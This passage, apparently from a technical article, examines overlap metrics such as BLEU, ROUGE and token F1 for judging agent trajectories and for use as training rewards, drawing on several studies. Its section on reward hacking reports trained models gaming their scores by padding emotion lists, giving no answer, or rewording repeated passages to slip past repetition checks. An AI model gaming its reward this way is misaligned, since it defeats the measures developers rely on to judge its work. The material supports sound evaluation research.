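| Trained on reasoning, calls and answers | 0.52 | 0.23 | 17.5% |
| Trained on calls and answers only | 0.57 | 0.38 | 86.0% |

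The first two versions have almost the same tool-set F1, but the first finished three times as many tasks. More than 99.9% of the second version's calls ran successfully, so broken calls don't explain the gap. It averaged 6.7 calls per task, and the test allowed only eight turns, so it may often have kept calling tools until it ran out of turns. Its sequence similarity was also lower, but that drop suggests a much smaller problem than the gap in finished tasks.

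A model can finish a task and still give a wrong answer. Ouajdi and colleagues measured answer quality by token F1 and by a score called numeric match, and both were low for every model. The highest token F1 was 0.15 and the highest numeric match was 9.8%. Numeric match compares numbers in the order they appear, the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If the reference is "Refunded 40 for order 5127" and the model writes "Order 5127: refunded 40", neither number matches. The low scores could mean that the models were usually wrong, or that they presented correct results in a different order.

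### Judging a trajectory without a reference

A list of every valid trajectory soon becomes too long to write down. Five independent lookups can come in 120 different orders, and alternative tools add more possibilities. If valid trajectories differ only in order, the evaluator can record which calls depend on which and accept any order that respects those dependencies. Alternative tools and retries are harder to foresee.

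Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, propose a method that needs no reference trajectory. It is called TRACE, but has no connection to the rubric of the same name for the structure of arguments. As the model works, TRACE stores each tool call, its inputs and its result in an *evidence bank*. An LLM judge then uses the bank to answer three questions:

1. *Efficiency.* Which stored results were needed for the final answer? The score is the number needed divided by the total.
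2. *Hallucination.* Does each written thought follow from the evidence collected before it? The score is the share of steps that don't.
3. *Adaptivity.* When a tool fails, does the model notice and try something sensible instead?

If the refund model makes its three calls plus an unnecessary search for kettle prices, its efficiency is 3/4. Swapping the two lookups doesn't change the score.

To test the method, Kim and colleagues took a benchmark with one reference trajectory per task and wrote other valid trajectories, taking account of dependencies between calls. They then inserted and labelled unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and failed tools. The evidence bank helped most with judging efficiency. GPT-4.1 identified unnecessary steps with 81.5% accuracy when it read the whole trajectory as plain text and 94.2% when it used the bank. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, accuracy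 rose from 55.7% to 70.5%. For hallucination and adaptivity, most of the judges already scored above 88% without the bank, so there was less to gain.

The researchers had inserted these flaws themselves, and an inserted step may be easier to spot than an unnecessary step a model takes on its own. On a second benchmark, where the judge had to count the unnecessary steps exactly, the bank made little difference to the larger models and slightly lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.

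TRACE counts a thought as a hallucination if it relies on something the model already knew, even if that knowledge is true. Its efficiency score measures waste among the calls the model made and doesn't account for a shorter route it missed. The score applies only after the model has reached the correct answer, so a separate check has to establish that the answer is correct.

TRACE could catch the wrong account number if the model wrote in a thought that the account was 8814, because the evidence bank would contain 8841. But the hallucination check is applied to the model's thoughts, not to the arguments of its tool calls. If the number appeared only in a call, or if the provider withheld the thoughts, the check would have nothing to compare, even though the payment to account 8814 would still be in the database.

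## Where overlap scores remain useful

An overlap score can be more informative when a user asks for a letter or an explanation, where quality depends on many words, than when a user asks for a refund, which fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. The strongest evidence comes from *BLEUBERI*, in which Chang and colleagues used BLEU to predict which of two replies people prefer, and then as a reward for training models.

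### Predicting which reply people prefer

Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. They left out ties. These prompts have no official answers, so the researchers had other models write reference replies. They then checked how often the user had picked the reply with the higher BLEU score.

| Method | Agreement with users |
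|---|---|
| Always choose the longer reply | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, references from five strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score replies. The paper lists the larger reward model at 75.6% in its introduction but 77.6% in its detailed results. By the higher figure, BLEU with five references achieved nearly three quarters of that model's improvement over always choosing the longer reply. The comparison favored BLEU, however, because it used answers to each prompt from five strong models, while the reward models saw no references.

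Reference length also mattered. Claude's references were about 1.6 times as long as the replies, and Gemini's were about 4.5 times as long. Because of BLEU's brevity penalty, making a reply 10% longer with the same n-gram precision raises its score by about 16% if the reference is 1.6 times the reply's original length, and by about 50% if it is 4.5 times. Very long references therefore make BLEU behave more like simply choosing the longer reply. Chang and colleagues suggest that agreement also fell as lengths diverged because unmatched n-grams obscure the useful ones. Using several references helps with both problems, because BLEU gives credit for an n-gram found in any of them and bases its length penalty on the reference closest in length to the reply.

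On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code but did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues think this is because equivalent mathematical expressions can look very different.

### Why comparing is easier than grading

Two examples from the paper show why BLEU can rank replies that it couldn't grade. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred reply scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the first had the right headings and the figure of 6.1 billion. Another user wanted to know whether some financial advice was fraudulent, with the answer in a data format called JSON. Both replies correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only the preferred one used JSON. It scored 0.087 and the other 0.027. (The paper prints these as 8.7 and 2.7, apparently out of 100.)

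BLEU ranks both pairs correctly, but no single pass mark accepts both preferred replies and rejects both non-preferred ones, because the non-preferred reply about population scored higher than the preferred reply about fraud. A pass mark has to work across prompts, where reference length and topic vocabulary vary. These affect both replies to the same prompt in much the same way, so they largely cancel out in a comparison between the two.

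Comparing two replies is also an easier task. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right, and the method doesn't have to determine whether either reply is correct. If one reply to the tank question ends with "17 minutes" and another with "18 minutes", BLEU can still score one higher than the other.

### BLEU as a training reward

Some training methods need only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues used one called GRPO, in which the model writes several replies to each prompt, eight in this case. If reply i scores sᵢ, and the group has mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, then the reply's *advantage* is

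$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In a group of two, scores of 0.095 and 0.090 give advantages of +1 and −1, as scores of 1 and 0 would. Low scores for long replies therefore do no harm if the ranking is right, but a meaningless difference in wording can have as much effect as a real difference in quality.

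The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 prompts, chosen because the models' first attempts had low BLEU scores. Most of the prompts came from writing tasks. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following tests, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Model | Before | Random rewards | Imitation of references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
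| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | – | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

As a reward, BLEU came close to the reward model. Random rewards did poorly, which rules out the possibility that any reward would have worked. However, both Qwen models did better when they were trained to imitate the references for the same number of steps. After a single pass over the data, the 7B model trained by imitation scored only 40.0.

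Two people also compared 120 pairs of replies from the 7B models trained with BLEU and with the reward model. One judged the BLEU model's reply at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second person may have preferred the other model's replies slightly more often. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU model scored higher on two sets of questions and about the same on a third.

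The choice of references again made a large difference. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, the 7B model averaged 45.3 with the dataset's own references, 42.4 with Claude's, and 34.6 with Gemini's, barely above its score before training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 in training.

Requiring the model to reason before answering lowered the result from 45.3 to 38.6. The researchers applied BLEU only to the final answer, so the length of the trace can't have lowered the reward directly. They also doubled the token limit and halved the batch size, which makes the comparison less exact. Their explanation is that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. The experiment doesn't show whether BLEU could teach a model to solve such problems, but BLEU agrees poorly with people on mathematics, which makes that less likely.

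### ROUGE rewards for open-ended answers

ROUGE-L worked less well as a reward in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to train small Qwen models with GRPO on open-ended questions and instructions, where responses averaged 185 words. On GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5, the 3B model's average fell from 3.59 to 3.37 and the 1.5B model's from 3.21 to 2.62. But when four of the researchers rated replies to 150 prompts, the 3B model improved slightly, from 3.21 to 3.31.

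The share of repeated two-word sequences in the 3B model's replies rose from 4.69% to 8.59%, and its replies became more generic. When a prompt asked it to categorise several AI technologies, the model defined each one instead. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward provided little training signal. When the reward came from PrefBERT, a small scoring model they had trained on human ratings, the 3B model scored 3.98 when rated by GPT-4 and 3.36 when rated by people.

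Yapei Chang worked on both this study and *BLEUBERI*, so a general preference for or against overlap scores is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The starting models may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used models that already followed instructions well, whereas the *BLEUBERI* models had much less training in following instructions. Matching the format and content of a good reference probably helps a model most when it is still learning to follow instructions.

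A reference trace can also be the target. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward for medical reasoning that divides the number of distinct words the model's trace shares with the reference by the number that appear in either, and penalizes repetition. This reward gave the model some useful guidance, but less than one based on known links between medical facts. Word overlap can be high even when a trace mentions all the right diseases and drugs but connects them wrongly.

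### Scoring actions and leaving the reasoning free

Overlap rewards have had clearer success when they score only a short, structured action and not the reasoning behind it. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used real bug reports to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write patches, which are sets of changes to a program's code. A badly formatted response earned −1. Any other response earned a score from 0 to 1 for how similar its patch was to the developer's, regardless of its reasoning.

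The trained model fixed 41.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size in early 2025. The full system wrote 500 patches for each bug and used tests to help choose one, so the reward doesn't explain all of the result. But patches were scored on whether the code worked, so resembling the developer's patch was not enough.

A low similarity score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a patch that differs from the reference may be wrong or may be another good fix. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that text similarity was unreliable below 0.5. Text similarity still improved code repair, though less than similarity judged by a language model.

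In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematics. They split 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 into steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given the problem and the earlier steps, and generated private reasoning followed by the next step. Its reward was 2M/T, where M is the amount of text in its step that matched DeepSeek-R1's step, and T is the combined length of both steps. This has the same form as token F1, but the matches must be in order.

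The method is meant for problems so hard that every attempt fails. A reward for correct answers then gives every attempt zero, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Similarity can still separate a better step from a worse one. These are average scores on mathematics tests that check the final answer:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
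| Reward for the final answer, starting from partial solutions | 26.6 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity of each step, then reward for the final answer | 28.3 |

The paper reports an average of 27.6 for step similarity, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9. The averages in the other rows match their listed scores. At 26.9, step similarity is only 0.3 points ahead of training that also starts from partial solutions but rewards the final answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting partway through a good solution.

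The gain also depended on discarding groups of attempts whose similarity scores were nearly equal. Without this filter, the average was 24.7, about the same as with no training. This is to be expected if GRPO turns tiny differences in wording into large advantages.

### What models learn to exploit

A model trained on a score may find ways to raise it without doing the task better, which researchers call *reward hacking*. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), early attempts to train on overlap scores produced text that had the right words but wasn't fluent. The problems are often less obvious with newer models.

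*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a video. Its reward ignored synonyms, so a longer list had more chances to match the reference, and the extra words reduced the reward only slightly. The model learned to list many emotion words, and the researchers added a penalty for length.

Token F1 is a common reward for search agents, models that look up information before giving a short answer. *SAAS* (2026) uses it because partial credit gives a smoother signal than marking answers right or wrong. However, SAAS applies its separate reward for efficient searching only when F1 is exactly 1, so partly correct answers don't earn it.

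*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares F1 with exact match as rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. It also tests F1 with penalties of 0.1 each for not searching and not answering.

| Reward in training | Exact match in testing | Token F1 in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |

The model trained on F1 did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when both were scored by F1. Early in training, its answers were slightly longer, averaging 2.85 tokens against 2.42. Later it often gave no answer, which earned zero, the same as a wrong answer. Adding penalties to the F1 reward fixed this. A missing answer also earns zero under exact match, so the comparison would be fairer if exact match had the same penalties.

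Verma reports a similar failure in *What Broke & Why* (2026). A search agent's F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. F1 doesn't always have this effect. In one run described in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the highest exact-match rate during training was 21.9% with an F1 reward and 21.6% with an exact-match reward. Anyone who trains on F1 should therefore track correctness separately, because accuracy can fall while the reward rises or holds steady.

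### Detecting copies and loops

Shared wording is direct evidence that one text copies another. Two independent solutions will often share a pair of words but rarely 13 in a row. The faulty copy of the tank solution, which changes only "16" to "18" near the end, shares 24 of the reference's 26 sequences of 13 words, while the correct solution by repeated subtraction shares none. This sensitivity to wording makes overlap a poor grader here but a good copy detector. However, it can miss a paraphrased copy, and long quotations or standard definitions can trigger false alarms.

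Evaluators can also compare a response with itself to find out whether a model is stuck in a loop. One simple measure is

$$\text{repetition}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Word overlap can still measure repetition within a trace, without a reference and at any length. If a trace consists of "Wait, let me check that again" 50 times over, it has 297 four-word sequences but only six different ones, so 98% of them repeat an earlier one. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reason in the user's language and found that it fell into repetitive output far less often than Qwen3.5-4B.

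Repetition can also be an early sign of reward hacking. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after one training method and fell to 7.52 after another. But longer texts tend to repeat more, so comparisons need texts of similar length. In *BLEUBERI*, the Qwen models trained by imitation had the highest repetition rates and also wrote the longest replies. For Llama, the BLEU-trained model repeated itself most, at 18.9%, even though its replies were the shortest, so length probably doesn't explain the repetition.

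A model can also learn to avoid these checks. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a model trained to write very long texts, with penalties for repeated n-grams and overlapping sentences. The model sometimes padded its texts with slightly reworded passages, which were harder to detect. A low repetition score therefore doesn't prove that a text keeps adding something new.

### Fixed formats and routine checks

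Overlap scores also work when the task leaves little freedom in wording. If a model must choose one of five labels or copy an invoice number, exact match is the natural score once the evaluator has extracted the answer. Token F1 can be useful for names and short phrases, but numbers and negations need a verifier.

Researchers can sometimes rearrange a task so that the two texts being compared have the same form. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), a language model reads a response and guesses the instruction behind it. The reward is the F1 score between the guess and the real instruction. Both texts are instructions, so differences in length and style should matter less than they do between a trace and a short answer. This reward can test whether a response is on topic, but it probably can't distinguish a full explanation ending in "16 minutes" from one ending in "17 minutes",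 since both would likely lead to the same guess about the tank.

Overlap scores give developers a quick way to flag changes in output when they update a model, prompt or program. They run the same questions before and after the update, with the same settings and required format, and read the pairs of outputs that overlap least. Chang and colleagues timed a fast version of BLEU at 0.8 milliseconds per example and an 8-billion-parameter reward model at 39 milliseconds, so developers can run the overlap check on every output.

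Low overlap with the old output is only a reason to inspect the new one, which may be better. An output with high overlap can still contain a wrong number, so developers should check final answers separately. When a change affects style or length, they also need a measure that allows for rewording. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) reports overlap scores alongside an LLM judge for this reason.
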